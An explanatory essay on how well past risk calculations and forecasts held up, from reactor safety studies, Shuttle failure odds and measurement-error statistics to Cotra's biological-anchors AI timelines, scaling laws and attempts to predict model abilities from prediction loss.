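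The study's account of how accidents happen held up better than its estimate of how often they happen. Rasmussen's team found that small leaks and operator mistakes mattered more than the sudden break of a large pipe, which had worried regulators most. The accident at Three Mile Island fit this finding, since a valve stuck open and the operators misread what was happening. Fukushima was a worse failure for the method, because one tsunami cut power to several reactors at once. A calculation that treats each plant separately and multiplies the failure rates of its parts can easily miss an event that disables everything together.

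Low rates can also sound safer than they are. Plous, in *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*, quotes a Ukrainian minister who put the odds of a meltdown at "one in 10,000 years" two months before Chernobyl. If he meant the odds for a single reactor, the world's roughly 400 reactors at the time would have had a meltdown about every 25 years.

NASA did much worse with the Space Shuttle. Before Challenger broke up in January 1986, on the programme's 25th flight, NASA's official estimate was one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the accident, objected in an appendix to its report that at this rate NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. Working engineers had given him figures nearer 1 in 100.

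Feynman also reported a much simpler estimate, which a safety officer had made by counting failures of earlier rockets. Of nearly 2,900 solid-fuel rocket flights, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Leaving out failures from early design problems might bring this to 1 in 50, and very careful work might bring it to a little better than 1 in 100. The Shuttle flew 135 times before it retired in 2011, and NASA lost Challenger and Columbia on two of those flights, or about 1 in 68. The official figure was too low by a factor of about 1,500. If it had been right, the chance of losing two or more Shuttles in 135 flights would have been about one in a million.

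Managers knew that hot gas had burned into the rubber seals of the booster rockets on earlier flights, in one case a third of the way through. Since that seal had survived, they described this as a "safety factor of three". The design did not allow for any burning, so the damage showed that nobody understood how the seals were behaving.

### Calculations that held up

In 1942 Edward Teller, a physicist on the American bomb project, suggested that an atomic explosion might make the nitrogen in the air fuse and set fire to the whole atmosphere. Colleagues soon judged this practically impossible. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller presented the full calculation in a Los Alamos report in August 1946, a year after the first explosions.

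They compared how fast fusing nitrogen would release energy with how fast the hot gas would radiate it away. The fire could spread only if the energy was released faster than it was lost. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen fuses at such temperatures, so they assumed a rate that they thought was higher than the true one could be. Even so, the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature, by a factor of about 1.6 in the most dangerous case, and they expected effects they had left out to widen the gap. They also wrote that the argument was complex and lacked a good experimental basis, and that further work was highly desirable.

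Countries have since set off more than 500 nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, the largest of them about 50 megatons. Because of the survivor problem, this record is only weak evidence for the method. The report's use of a bound matters more. The designers of Bravo tried to predict what would happen and overlooked a reaction. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller asked whether disaster was possible even if the reaction went as fast as it could, so their conclusion could hold despite a large error in their numbers. But the margin was only 1.6, and a reaction they had never thought of could still have made the conclusion wrong.

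Theory does best where people have tested it on very similar cases. Physicists' calculations of the strength of the electron's magnetism from quantum theory agree with measurements to about one part in a trillion. In 1846 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier concluded from oddities in the orbit of Uranus that an unknown planet was pulling on it, and observers in Berlin found Neptune within one degree of the position he predicted. Le Verrier then applied the same reasoning to oddities in the orbit of Mercury and predicted another planet close to the Sun, which astronomers named Vulcan. Vulcan does not exist. Einstein showed in 1915 that the oddities arise because Newton's theory of gravity is slightly wrong near the Sun. Le Verrier could not tell from his calculations alone which of the two planets was real.

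### How often do stated margins fail?

Castle Bravo and the Shuttle are famous examples because the estimates were so far off. They can't show how often careful calculations are wrong. Larger, less selective samples exist for measurements. Measurements differ from theory-derived estimates, but researchers still have to judge their margins of error partly by reasoning about what might have gone wrong, and better measurements can later test that judgement.

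Scientists usually state the margin of error as a standard error. If errors follow a normal distribution, about 98% of results lie within 2.3 standard errors of the truth. *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants* (Henrion and Fischhoff, 1986) reviewed the history of quantities such as the speed of light and found that physicists consistently understated their errors. *The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise* (Hammitt and Shlyakhter, 1999) describes the test, which counts how often a new value falls more than 2.3 of the old standard errors from the old value. This should happen 2% of the time, but by the paper's summary it happened between about 10% and 40% of the time. The blog Overcoming Bias gives a wider range from the same study, with 7% for 306 estimates of particle properties and 7% to 57% for seven smaller sets, whose median was 14%.

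Several measurements of the speed of light between 1935 and 1941 agreed on a value about 17 kilometres per second too low. aleph.se's *Scientific progress goes zig-zag* reproduces Henrion and Fischhoff's plot, in which the value jumps by far more than the error bars. Some physicists at the time proposed that the speed of light was changing.

Shlyakhter (1994), in *An Improved Framework for Uncertainty Analysis*, compared 340 pairs of old and new measurements from nuclear and particle physics, keeping only pairs in which the new value was at least four times as precise. Between 15% and 30% of the old values were off by more than two standard errors, whereas a normal distribution predicts 5%. About 5% were off by more than four, roughly 700 times the expected rate. If anything, these figures understate the errors, because Shlyakhter dropped every error larger than ten standard errors to exclude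 blunders.

*Not Normal* (Bailey, 2016) has the largest sample, with 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities, and compares every pair of results for the same quantity. The table gives the share of pairs that differed by more than two combined standard errors, and the share that differed by more than five.

| Type of measurement | More than 2 apart | More than 5 apart |
|---|---|---|
| Bell curve, for comparison | 4.6% | 0.00006% |
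| Stable particles | 9.1% | 0.7% |
| All particle physics | 16% | 2.4% |
| Medicine | 18% | 2.0% |
| Nuclear physics | 16% | 3.3% |
| Fundamental constants | 22% | 7.8% |
| Same sample sent to many laboratories | 35% | 12% |

Small disagreements between measurements are two to eight times as common as a bell curve predicts. Large ones are tens of thousands of times as common or more, so a bell curve is a poor guide to the extreme cases that matter for safety. Physicists judged their own errors no better than medical researchers did, although their measurements were more precise. Error estimates for the fundamental constants were poor despite the constants' importance, partly because Newton's gravitational constant is notoriously hard to measure.

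Six experienced national laboratories did much better when they measured physical standards such as length and mass, and their errors came close to the bell curve. But when the same laboratories measured chemicals, such as mercury in salmon, they had large errors about as often as everyone else.

Most AI estimates are more like forecasts than measurements, and forecasts do worse. Shlyakhter (1994), in *Uncertainty Estimates in Scientific Models*, compared forecasts of American energy use in 1990 with actual use. The forecasters had given low, middle and high figures for each sector, and he assumed that the low-to-high range covered only 68% of outcomes, which is generous to them. The error was still more than 100 times the implied standard error in 144 of 544 cases. Some of those ranges must have been extremely narrow, and Shlyakhter excluded these cases. Even for the rest, the curve he fitted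 implies that nearly half of the true values were more than two standard errors from the forecast. The forecasts made in 1987 were more accurate than those made in 1983, but their ranges were also narrower, so outcomes fell outside them just as often. United Nations population forecasts showed a similar pattern.

Shlyakhter proposes widening error margins based on how far off similar estimates have been. For physical measurements, a 95% range should extend about 3.8 standard errors each way instead of two, and for forecasts it should extend even further.

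There are exceptions here too. Hammitt and Shlyakhter report that weather forecasters judge the chance of rain very well and that physicians estimate patients' chances of survival reasonably well. Forecasters make many similar predictions and soon learn whether they were right. Financial analysts also get plenty of feedback but still overestimate the growth of company earnings, so feedback alone may not be enough when people have a reason to be optimistic.

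### What the errors have in common

Most of the large errors came from a process that the calculation left out: the flow of heat inside the Earth, the lithium-7 reaction in the Bravo test, and a tsunami that hit several reactors at once. Trying different input values would not have revealed any of these omissions. Bailey gives a smaller example from the LEP collider at CERN. For five years, nobody realised that electric current leaking from local railway lines was disturbing the magnets, which affected the measured mass of a particle called the Z boson. Physicists found the cause only after better monitoring showed a variation they could not explain.

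The error in the Frisch-Peierls memorandum came from an assumed or borrowed number that nobody had measured. The formula was sound, but it cubed that number. The Dutch power-line calculation also depended heavily on a number with little evidence behind it.

People also tend to stop checking once they get the answer they want or expect. Ord and colleagues call this expectation bias and think it especially likely in risk assessment, where one side hopes to show safety and the other danger. aleph.se describes a milder version that needs no dishonesty, in which researchers look for mistakes when a result seems odd but not when it seems right. Bailey found signs of this in physics, where two measurements agree better when published at about the same time. Disagreement was greatest in the studies that sent one sample to many laboratories, where nobody knew what answer to expect. Some of the agreement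 in other fields may therefore come from shared expectations. NASA's managers needed a Shuttle safe enough to fly often, and their estimate of its failure risk differed from their own engineers' by a factor of 1,000.

The stated range was often the least reliable part of a calculation. Kelvin narrowed his range for the age of the Earth as he grew more confident, and it moved further from the truth. Rasmussen's estimate of the reactor accident rate may have been only a few times too low, but reviewers had objected to its margins before the first accident. A range covers only the uncertainty that the analyst has thought of. Youden wrote in *Systematic errors in physical constants* that laboratories' calculated errors had no more to do with their real errors than the neatness of the room did.

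To decide how much to widen a range, an analyst needs a record of past errors of the same kind. Physicists have decades of repeated measurements, and even the Shuttle's managers could have used 2,900 earlier rocket flights. No such record exists for most catastrophic AI risks. An analyst can borrow Shlyakhter's factor for forecasts, but it comes from work on energy and population, where people had long series of data and the quantity being forecast already existed.

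## Did calculations of the compute needed for human-level AI hold up?

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, calculated when AI might match human abilities. Her median estimate was about 2050. It is too early to check that date, but she based it partly on forecasts of how fast computing power and AI methods would improve, and both have improved much faster than she expected.

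In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) estimated how much compute it would take to train transformative AI (TAI) with the methods of 2020, then estimated when a developer could afford that much. TAI here means AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

### The biological anchors

Cotra used the human brain as her reference point because it is the only working example of general intelligence. The brain has between 10<sup>14</sup> and 10<sup>15</sup> synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and a signal crosses each one roughly once a second. Her central estimate for the brain was the equivalent of 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second. She allowed a transformative model ten times that, or 10<sup>16</sup>, because the software of 2020 seemed cruder than the brain.

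That is only the compute needed to run the model. The compute needed to train it also depends on how much experience it needs, and estimates of that based on biology can differ widely. Cotra used six of them, which she called biological anchors.

Three of the anchors take the neural networks of 2020 and scale them up to brain size:

$$\text{training compute} = F \times H \times K P^{\alpha}$$

$F$ is the compute for each second of experience, here 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP. $H$ is the number of seconds of experience in one training example. The last term is the number of examples, which grows with $P$, the number of adjustable values in the model. Cotra estimated $K$ and $\alpha$ from theory and from results on smaller networks, with a default $\alpha$ of about 0.8.

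She called $H$ the effective horizon length, meaning the amount of experience needed to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. A model learning to predict the next word gets this feedback almost at once, while one learning to manage a long project might have to finish the project first. Cotra considered anything from a second to several years plausible and named this as her largest source of uncertainty, so she made three anchors, with short, medium and long horizons. In the middle of the medium range, one example lasts about eight hours, or 30,000 seconds. Her median of 3 × 10<sup>34</sup> FLOP then implies about 100 trillion examples.

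The genome anchor uses the same formula with long horizons, but the model has only as many adjustable values as the human genome has bytes, so the model needs far fewer examples.

The lifetime anchor starts from the computation a brain does by age 32 instead of using the formula. A 32-year-old has lived for about a billion seconds, so a brain doing 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second has done 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP by then. Because machines learn from many more examples than people do, Cotra multiplied this by 1,000, a factor she admitted was somewhat arbitrary. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, had already trained on about 100 human lifetimes' worth of text.

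The evolution anchor is an estimate of the computation done by every animal brain since nervous systems appeared about 600 million years (roughly 10<sup>16</sup> seconds) ago. Most animals with neurons have been tiny, so Cotra took the nematode worm as the average ancestor. About 10<sup>21</sup> worms, each doing 10,000 FLOP per second, together do 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP per second, which comes to 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP over the whole period.

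Cotra then cut off the low end because if 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, about the size of the largest training run of 2019, were enough, some company would already have built TAI and made a fortune. This removed about 30% of the probability from the lifetime anchor and much less from the others. The weights below are Cotra's, and the medians come from a 2022 summary by Epoch AI.

| Anchor | Median compute (FLOP) | Weight |
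|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10<sup>28</sup> | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10<sup>32</sup> | 20% |
| Genome | 10<sup>33</sup> | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10<sup>34</sup> | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10<sup>37</sup> | 15% |
| Evolution | 10<sup>41</sup> | 10% |
| None of these is enough | – | 10% |

The weights are her own judgements, as she acknowledged. For the last row, she assumed that TAI would not arrive this century. If you add the weights from the top row down, the total reaches half within the medium-horizon anchor, so the strange anchors at either end have little effect on the median.

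### When could anyone afford it?

According to Epoch AI's summary, Cotra assumed that better methods would double training efficiency every two to three years, that the price of compute would halve every 2.5 years, and that spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025. These rates correspond to yearly factors of about 1.32, 1.32 and 1.41, so effective compute would grow about 2.5× a year.

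The rest is a division. If the compute needed is $C$, the largest run today uses $C_0$, and effective compute grows by a factor $g$ each year, the wait in years is:

$$t = \frac{\log_{10}(C / C_0)}{\log_{10} g}$$

Training GPT-3 took about 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, and the middle of Cotra's estimates is around 10<sup>35</sup>, a gap of 12 orders of magnitude. If compute grew 2.5-fold a year, or about 0.4 orders of magnitude, closing that gap would take 30 years from 2020, which gives 2050.

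Cotra's full model used the whole spread of compute estimates. It assumed that spending would surge before 2025 but never exceed 1% of the largest country's GDP, and that chip prices would stop falling after a millionfold improvement. It gave a 10% chance of TAI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and about 78% by 2100. Cotra rounded the median to 2050.

In 2023 Tom Davidson extended the model in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*. He defined effective compute as the same product, which Open Philanthropy writes as software times FLOP per dollar times dollars spent. The main addition was that AI would start doing some of the research itself, so growth would speed up as the models improved. By one account, this moved the median from 2053 to 2043. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) gives 2040 for Davidson's preferred settings.

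### What the data showed

Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, February 2026) compared these forecasts with what had happened. Alexander relied on John Crox, who in 2025 checked Davidson's model against Epoch AI's measurements of the previous five years. The table compares those measurements with the growth rates Cotra assumed.

| Growth per year | Cotra's assumption | Measured |
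|---|---|---|
| Physical compute in the largest runs | 1.9× | 3.6× |
| Algorithmic progress | 1.3× | 3.0× |
| Effective compute | 2.5× | 10.7× |

Alexander's post gives the assumed total as 3.6× instead of 2.5×. That is probably a slip, since 3.6× is also the measured growth of physical compute alone, and Crox too puts the rate in Davidson's original model at about 2.5×. (The post also has 10<sup>45</sup> FLOP for the evolution anchor, where Cotra has 10<sup>41</sup>.)

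The first row overstates Cotra's error, because her 1.9× was for the years after 2025 and she had expected faster growth before then. Alexander thinks she was close on spending and chip prices, and that she mainly failed to foresee developers running each training job for longer. No similar caveat applies to the second row.

At a growth rate of 2.5× a year, 12 orders of magnitude take about 30 years. At Alexander's 3.6×, they take 21.6 years. At the measured 10.7×, they take 11.7 years, which moves the date from 2050 to about 2032. Correcting only algorithmic progress would have given 2036.

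Errors in the anchors affect Cotra's forecast less than errors in the growth rates. If TAI needs 1,000 times more compute than her middle estimate, her date becomes 7.5 years later at her growth rate, but only 2.9 years later at the measured rate of 10.7× a year. The growth rates moved her date by 18 years, and the anchors would have to be wrong by a factor of more than 10 million to move it as much. At the measured rate, the largest training run would pass even the evolution anchor by about 2037.

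The compute requirement still matters. Alexander reports that Davidson's model gives 2030 with Epoch AI's numbers, but Crox had changed two things. The new growth rates alone moved full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034. Crox also judged that the AI systems of 2024 could already do about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, which implied that full automation needed about 5,000 times less compute than Davidson had thought. That change alone moved the date to 2032. Both changes together moved it to 2030 or slightly earlier, and Crox conceded that the 2.5% was hard to support with data.

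The growth rates have been tested, but the lifetime anchor is the only anchor that has. At the measured rate, effective compute passed 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP around 2025, and nothing on the scale of the Industrial Revolution followed, which suggests that Cotra was right to give this anchor a weight of only 5%.

Alexander argues that the short-horizon anchor can also be ruled out, because AI systems can already do most tasks that take a person seconds, and by early 2026 they were managing tasks of several hours. He finds the long-horizon anchor unlikely, since people can usually split a project of several years into shorter pieces. But Cotra's horizon depends on how a model learns a task, so it can be much shorter than the task itself. She pointed out that a model might learn to handle a whole customer-service call mostly by learning to predict the next few words. Systems that learned mainly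 from short examples and can now work for hours are, if anything, evidence for her short-horizon anchor.

### Why the estimate of algorithmic progress was low

Cotra took her figure for algorithmic progress mainly from a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They retrained six image-recognition models dating from 2012 to 2019 and measured how much compute each needed to match AlexNet, the best model of 2012. The 2019 model needed 1/44 as much compute as AlexNet. The compute required halved about every 16 months, or fell by a factor of about 1.7 a year.

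She then slowed this rate to a halving every two to three years. She expected slower gains on a broad ability that nobody could yet measure than on a narrow test with a clear score, which researchers had been working on directly. Her reasoning was sensible, but the adjustment was in the wrong direction. Later research found that measured progress can differ tenfold depending on the task, and that it is slow on easy tasks, where researchers have already found most of the savings. By 2019 matching AlexNet was easy, so it left much less room for improvement than the hard task of advancing the best language models.

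Cotra had warned that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent less time on this input than on any other main part of the model. The Dutch power-line calculation had the same weakness.

The measured rate is itself an estimate. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines it by the compute saved in reaching a given level of ability, so the result depends on which ability and level are chosen.

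*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, from February 2026, collects three fairly similar estimates of the yearly rate of algorithmic progress. Epoch AI found that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, a 2.8× reduction per year. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed about 4×, and a 2025 analysis of model prices by Gundlach and colleagues found about 3×.

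A much higher figure comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation. Its *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) compares models from 2023 to 2025 and estimates that the compute needed to match an ability another model had already reached fell by 16× to 60× a year, including improvements made after pretraining. A commenter objected that two or three models drive the result, including Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers are widely believed to have used extra compute to make up for inefficient methods. Such models are easy to match with much less compute. Without them, the commenter expected a figure close to the usual one.

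Catch-up speed is also weak evidence of how fast the most advanced models improve, and Cotra's date depends on those models. Even so, the plausible range is wide enough to matter. At the 6× a year that Genewein and colleagues cite, the gap of 12 orders of magnitude closes in nine years instead of 11.7.

### Critics who found the weak input

The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that Cotra's model rested on one assumption, the continuation of Moore's Law, the long-running trend of computing getting cheaper. If the trend never stops, someone can eventually afford to simulate all of evolution, and the anchors hardly matter. Alexander replied, probably correctly, that the trend only has to last until there is enough compute, and that it looks likely to. Nostalgebraist also complained, almost in passing, that the forecast of algorithmic progress came from one paper about image classifiers, and this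 turned out to be the more important objection. Another early critique, *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*, observed that Cotra had spent most of her time on the compute requirement and relatively little on the growth rates, and disagreed with her about the growth rates.

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, made a more technical criticism in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*. He argued that Cotra's result was too confident because she had given the compute requirement a wide probability distribution but treated the growth rates as single fixed values. If she had given even odds to algorithmic progress of 1.3× and 3× a year, the simple division would give 2050 in one case and 2036 in the other, which moves a good deal of probability to the early dates. Her actual model gave only an 8% chance of TAI before 2030.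 Hobbhahn, who had two more years of data, also expected faster algorithmic progress than she did. In December 2023 he moved his own median to 2030 or earlier.

### Was the method itself at fault?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, rejected the approach. He saw no reason to infer how much computation an AI would need from the amount used by brains or evolution. He also expected new ideas to upset the calculation in ways that assuming a steady rate of algorithmic progress could not capture. If the methods of 2020 would not succeed until the 2050s, he thought, researchers would find better ones sooner. He concluded that the date had to be earlier than Cotra's whether or not deep learning worked quickly.

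Yudkowsky was closer than Cotra on the date, but Alexander sides with Cotra about what drives progress, because the gains since 2020 have come mostly from more compute and steadily better use of it, as she assumed.

*Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* argues that Yudkowsky mostly attacked assumptions about how TAI would arrive that Cotra had explicitly not made. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky agrees with most of the criticisms he has heard of the method but defends it as a way to set limits on timelines. He reasons that training one enormous model with 2020 methods is a crude way to build TAI, so if that would work by the 2050s, some cleverer way should work earlier.

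The 2050s still hold up as a latest date for transformative AI (TAI). But people who must prepare safeguards in time need the earliest plausible date, and Cotra's numbers were weakest there. She even suspected that her model overstated the chance of TAI in the near future, because it left out obstacles such as regulation.

Yudkowsky also had the history of such forecasts in mind. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec used the brain's computing speed to predict human-level AI by 2010, which was wrong. In 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg used much the same method and arrived at the late 2020s, which is close to many current forecasts. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* calls this a surprisingly good record compared with what other people were probably saying at the time. But Moravec used this method twice in about a decade and got dates 30 years apart.

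A critic who answered Alexander in 2026 defended Yudkowsky on the method as well as the date. Multiplying rough guesses can work well. If five guesses are each wrong by about a factor of two in random directions, the product is typically wrong by a factor of four or five. But this works only if every guess has some connection to the truth, and averaging several bad estimates doesn't help. The critic thinks the nematodes show that this connection was missing. Alexander had pointed out that the evolution anchor barely affects the median. The critic replied that a process that can produce such an anchor should make people doubt the other anchors too.

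They also disagree about reasoning models, which since 2024 have worked through a problem at length before answering. These models use the extra compute when answering, not in training. The critic considers this exactly the kind of change that Yudkowsky predicted, since GPT-5 probably used less than ten times the training compute of GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had used about 100 times more than the one before. Alexander thinks it is a bend in the trend of a quantity that Cotra wasn't forecasting, and too small to matter over 12 orders of magnitude. Another participant added that long answers soon cost more than hiring a person, which limits how far the method can go. How big the change looks depends partly on how reasoning is counted. Counting it as algorithmic progress gives a rate well above 3× a year, which Cotra's framework can accommodate, but this makes the error in her input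 even larger.

### Did the answer come first?

A commenter on Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post suggested that "social pressures and vibes" had more or less fixed Cotra's date in advance, so that if she had got algorithmic progress right, she would have adjusted something else until the answer sounded reasonable again. The commenter meant the ordinary motivated thinking that most people do, not dishonesty. Ord and colleagues have the same worry about risk assessments.

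Alexander considered this explanation and came to doubt it. Cotra had used the only suitable study of algorithmic progress available, so she had little room to choose a different number, and he thinks her date would still have been much too late if she had rounded the number up. The arithmetic mostly supports him. If progress continues at the 1.7× a year that Hernandez and Brown measured, simple division gives 2044. Cotra's use of a lower rate therefore explains about six of the 18 years, and the evidence published at the time couldn't have accounted for most of the rest.

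The commenter replied that Cotra had found other ways to shorten her forecast, and counted about five such changes in Cotra (2022), *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, none of them simply a higher rate of algorithmic progress. Cotra wrote that the changes came mostly from thinking and talking to people, and much less from events. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* records that they moved her median from 2050 to 2040. The update came out in August 2022, a few months before ChatGPT made early dates sound much more reasonable to everyone else, which counts a little against the commenter's theory. But a model whose median can move by ten years with hardly any new data leaves a lot of room for its maker's expectations to affect the result.

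## Can prediction loss show what a model will be able to do?

Cotra's date depended on many guesses linking the brain to the first transformative model. Estimates based on prediction loss need fewer guesses, because developers can measure loss on any model and forecast it before they train a larger one. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies base shared limits partly on prediction loss. Forecasts of loss have been very accurate, but predicting what a model with a given loss will be able to do has been much harder.

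### Why loss falls so predictably

In 2020 Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues, mostly at OpenAI, trained language models of many sizes on varying amounts of text. A lecture on MIT OpenCourseWare gives the ranges. The models had between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters (adjustable values), and the training text ran from 22 million to 23 billion tokens, the words and parts of words that a model reads one at a time. Whichever resource the team increased, the loss fell along the same kind of curve, a power law:

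$$L(X) \propto X^{-\alpha}$$

When other resources are plentiful, each doubling of the number of parameters, the amount of text or the compute multiplies the loss by a fixed factor, $2^{-\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ depends on the resource. For compute, $\alpha$ was about 0.05, so each doubling cut the loss by about 3.4% and each tenfold increase cut it by about 11%. Researchers call these relationships scaling laws.

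There is no settled theory of why the curve has this shape. Eric Michaud and colleagues proposed one explanation in 2023. Suppose that predicting text takes a great many separate skills, and that the $k$-th most common skill is needed with a frequency proportional to $k^{-(\alpha+1)}$. A model learns the common skills first because they reduce the loss most. After it has learned $n$ of them, the loss it could still remove comes from all the rarer ones:

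$$\sum_{k>n} k^{-(\alpha+1)} \approx \frac{n^{-\alpha}}{\alpha}$$

In this explanation, loss falls as a power law in the number of skills learned, even though the model learns each skill in one jump. The power law arises partly because the explanation assumes that how often each skill is needed also follows one, though word frequencies do follow a law of this kind. If the explanation is right, a smooth loss curve is the sum of many small jumps and doesn't show which skill the model will learn next.

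Scaling laws are curves that researchers fit to data, and several curves can fit the same data. The 2020 results implied that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about five times larger and train it on less than twice as much text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and found that model size and the amount of text should each grow about threefold. The 2020 team had used one training schedule for runs of every length, which made the shorter runs look worse than they were. To test the new rule, DeepMind trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It clearly outperformed DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had four times as many parameters and used about the same compute.

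The formula changed too. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) gives the version that researchers now use most, where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the amount of text, and the other letters are constants fitted to the data:

$$L(N, D) = e + \frac{a}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{b}{D^{\beta}}$$

The new constant $e$ is a floor, a loss that remains however large the model and however much text it reads. DeepMind's estimate was 1.69. *A Quick Note on AI Scaling Asymptotes* rewrites both formulas in terms of compute alone, and its versions give these losses:

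| Training compute (FLOP) | 2020 formula | 2022 formula |
|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>21</sup> | 2.35 | 2.34 |
| 10<sup>23</sup> | 1.87 | 2.01 |
| 10<sup>25</sup> | 1.48 | 1.85 |
| 10<sup>30</sup> | 0.83 | 1.72 |

At 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP, not far beyond the largest of the 2020 experiments, the 2020 and 2022 formulas predict losses too close to tell apart. At 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, the predictions differ by a quarter, and the 2020 formula's is already below the minimum loss that the 2022 formula allows at any scale.

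Extrapolation works much better when a developer keeps its methods and data fixed. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 describes fitting a power law to small models trained with at most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute. The curve accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on a set of OpenAI's own code that was not in the training data. Few theory-derived estimates have held up over so large a range. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) reports that researchers can also use loss on one body of text to predict loss on another, at up to about 20 times the compute of the runs they fitted.

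### Do abilities appear suddenly?

The same GPT-4 report describes a test on which OpenAI's larger models had previously done worse than its smaller ones. The test asked whether a bet had been wise when someone made it, regardless of how it turned out. Anyone extending the earlier trend would have predicted that GPT-4 would do worse still, but it got nearly every question right. The loss fell smoothly throughout, even as the trend on this test reversed.

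In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues called such jumps "emergent abilities", meaning abilities that smaller models lack and larger ones have. In one of their examples, models had to add and subtract three-digit numbers and multiply two-digit ones. The scores of OpenAI's GPT-3 models stayed close to zero over several orders of magnitude of compute, then rose sharply at about 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. The scores of Google's LaMDA models did the same at about 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. If important abilities appear this way, tests on small models can't be used to predict them.

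A year later, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo at Stanford argued that many of these jumps came from how researchers had scored the answers. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts only if all ten are right. If the model gets each token right with probability $p$, it gets the whole answer right with probability $p^{10}$, which is 0.1% when $p$ is 0.5, 11% when $p$ is 0.8 and 60% when $p$ is 0.95. Steady improvement on each token therefore looks like a sudden jump in the final score. When the Stanford team rescored GPT-3's arithmetic with partial credit, most of the jump disappeared. They also produced apparent jumps in image-recognition networks by choosing an all-or-nothing score.

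This is of limited help to forecasters, because many of the abilities that worry people are all-or-nothing in practice. A ten-step break-in that fails at the ninth step has failed, even if a researcher would give it partial credit. To forecast the jump, a forecaster needs to know in advance which steps matter and how to score each one, and usually nobody knows this for an ability that no model has yet shown.

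Du et al. (2024) found that scoring does not fully explain sudden gains in ability. On some tasks, models did no better than random guessing until their pretraining loss fell below a particular value, even when the scores gave partial credit. Models of different sizes with the same loss performed about equally well, as long as the text, tokenization and network design stayed the same. This makes loss a better predictor of ability than size or compute.

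*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports a similar result even when the researchers varied the network's design at random, as long as the mixture of training text stayed fixed. But the curve linking loss to ability differed greatly from task to task, and on some tasks a lower loss did not always mean a better score. Researchers have to measure the curve for each task separately.

Forecasts can be good when performance on a task improves smoothly with scale. One group predicted the accuracy of models with 7 and 13 billion parameters from small models that together used 1% as much compute. The predictions were within two percentage points on four multiple-choice tests but missed by an average of 6.9 points on four others. These were ordinary tests on which small models already had some success, so predicting the scores was much easier than predicting when a new ability will appear.

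Loss can mislead about capability partly because it depends on the probabilities a model assigns, while a user sees only its final answer. Imagine ten questions with one-token answers. Model A gives the right answer a probability of 0.51 on nine of them and 0.01 on the tenth. Model B gives the right answer 0.49 on all ten, and always gives some wrong answer 0.51. If each model picks its most likely answer, A gets nine right and B gets none. But B has the lower average loss, 0.71 against 1.07, because A gave the right answer to the tenth question so little probability. Real models rarely behave this way, but the example shows that a model with lower loss is not guaranteed to be more accurate.

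### The direct approach

In 2023 Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI tried to infer a model's abilities from its loss without using any tests. *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* (Liu, 2024) explains their "direct approach". They asked how much text a judge would have to read to tell a model's writing from a human's. If nobody could tell the two apart over the length of a scientific paper, the model could presumably write scientific papers.

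Even a perfect predictor of human writing would have some loss, because people are not fully predictable. That minimum is the entropy of the text, $H$, and the amount by which a model's loss $L$ exceeds it is the excess loss, $\varepsilon = L - H$. Now give a text to an ideal judge, who knows exactly how likely a human and the model each are to write any given token. The judge starts with even odds. After each token, the judge multiplies the odds in favour of a human by the human probability of that token divided by the model's probability. If a human did write the text, the logarithm of the odds grows by $\varepsilon$ per token on average, because the average logarithm of that ratio is exactly the excess loss. To reach odds of $r$ to 1, the judge therefore needs about this many tokens:

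$$K = \frac{\ln r}{\varepsilon}$$

If the excess loss is 0.01 nats (natural-log units) per token, the judge needs ln 10 ÷ 0.01, or about 230 tokens (roughly 170 English words), to reach odds of 10 to 1. Reaching odds of 100 to 1 takes twice as many tokens, and halving the excess loss also doubles the number.

A scaling law then converts this length into the training compute required. Under the 2022 formula, a model trained on 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP has an excess loss of about 0.16, so an ideal judge could tell its text from human text within 15 tokens. Reducing the excess loss to 0.01 would take nearly 10<sup>33</sup> FLOP. Liu calculates that scaling up a GPT-style model until it produced human-like science papers would cost about 200 years of world GDP.

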